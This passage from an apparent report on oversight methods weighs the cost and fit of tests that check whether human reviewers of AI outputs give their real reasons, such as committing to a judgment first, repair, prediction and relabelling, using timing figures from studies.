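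Relabelling also requires deception. An overseer who learns that her employer attributed her comment to someone else may stop trusting the records she works with. Showing the comment without a name avoids the lie, though she may then guess that it is hers.

### What a team can afford

Researchers have tested only parts of these procedures on people overseeing AI. In some studies, doctors judged cases before and after seeing AI advice, but the studies mostly measured whether their answers improved. Everett and colleagues also collected the doctors' evidence for and against each diagnosis, but they graded its quality and didn't check whether it had caused the verdict. Using these tests to find out whether an overseer's stated reasons are her real ones is still largely a proposal.

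| Test | Nearest use so far | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit first | Doctors with AI advice | Routine review when mistakes are costly |
| Repair | Scientific reviewers of a fake paper | Audit sample |
| Prediction | Films and moral dilemmas, with a program predicting | Occasional audit of past comments |
| Fitted weights | Homes, films and moral dilemmas | Routine, if software records the features |
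| Relabelling | Logic problems | Small audit sample, with consent |

Committing to a judgment before seeing the model's answer is the easiest test to build into daily work, but Lehner and Yeo note that it adds to the workload because people must work through every case without the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who judged first took 57 seconds longer per case, which was not a reliable difference. The difference was 92 seconds when the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions. An extra 92 seconds on each of 200 code changes would add about five hours. A team might reserve this step for payment code and let reviewers see the model's answer immediately for a change to a help page.

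The first record should also be short. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people took a median of 4.73 minutes to score outputs against a detailed list of criteria and 1.92 minutes to choose the better of two outputs. For routine use, a verdict, a confidence rating and one line of reasons may be enough. Based on the same figures, asking the reviewer to score every feature of every change could more than double her work, so fitted weights are probably practical only when software records most of the features.

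The repair test suits an audit because someone has to make each fix and someone has to judge the result. The invented example needs 200 repeat judgments, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each, plus the time for repairs. An AI agent could save time by making many of the fixes, but a person would still have to check that it had changed nothing else. The prediction test takes less work because the comments already exist, and a language model could take the stranger's place if its predictions proved as good as a person's.

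The team should choose the audited cases at random and be careful about using the results to grade individual reviewers. If reviewers lose standing whenever they refuse a repaired change, they will learn to approve repaired changes. Their objections will then look more faithful, but they will find it harder to report a second flaw.
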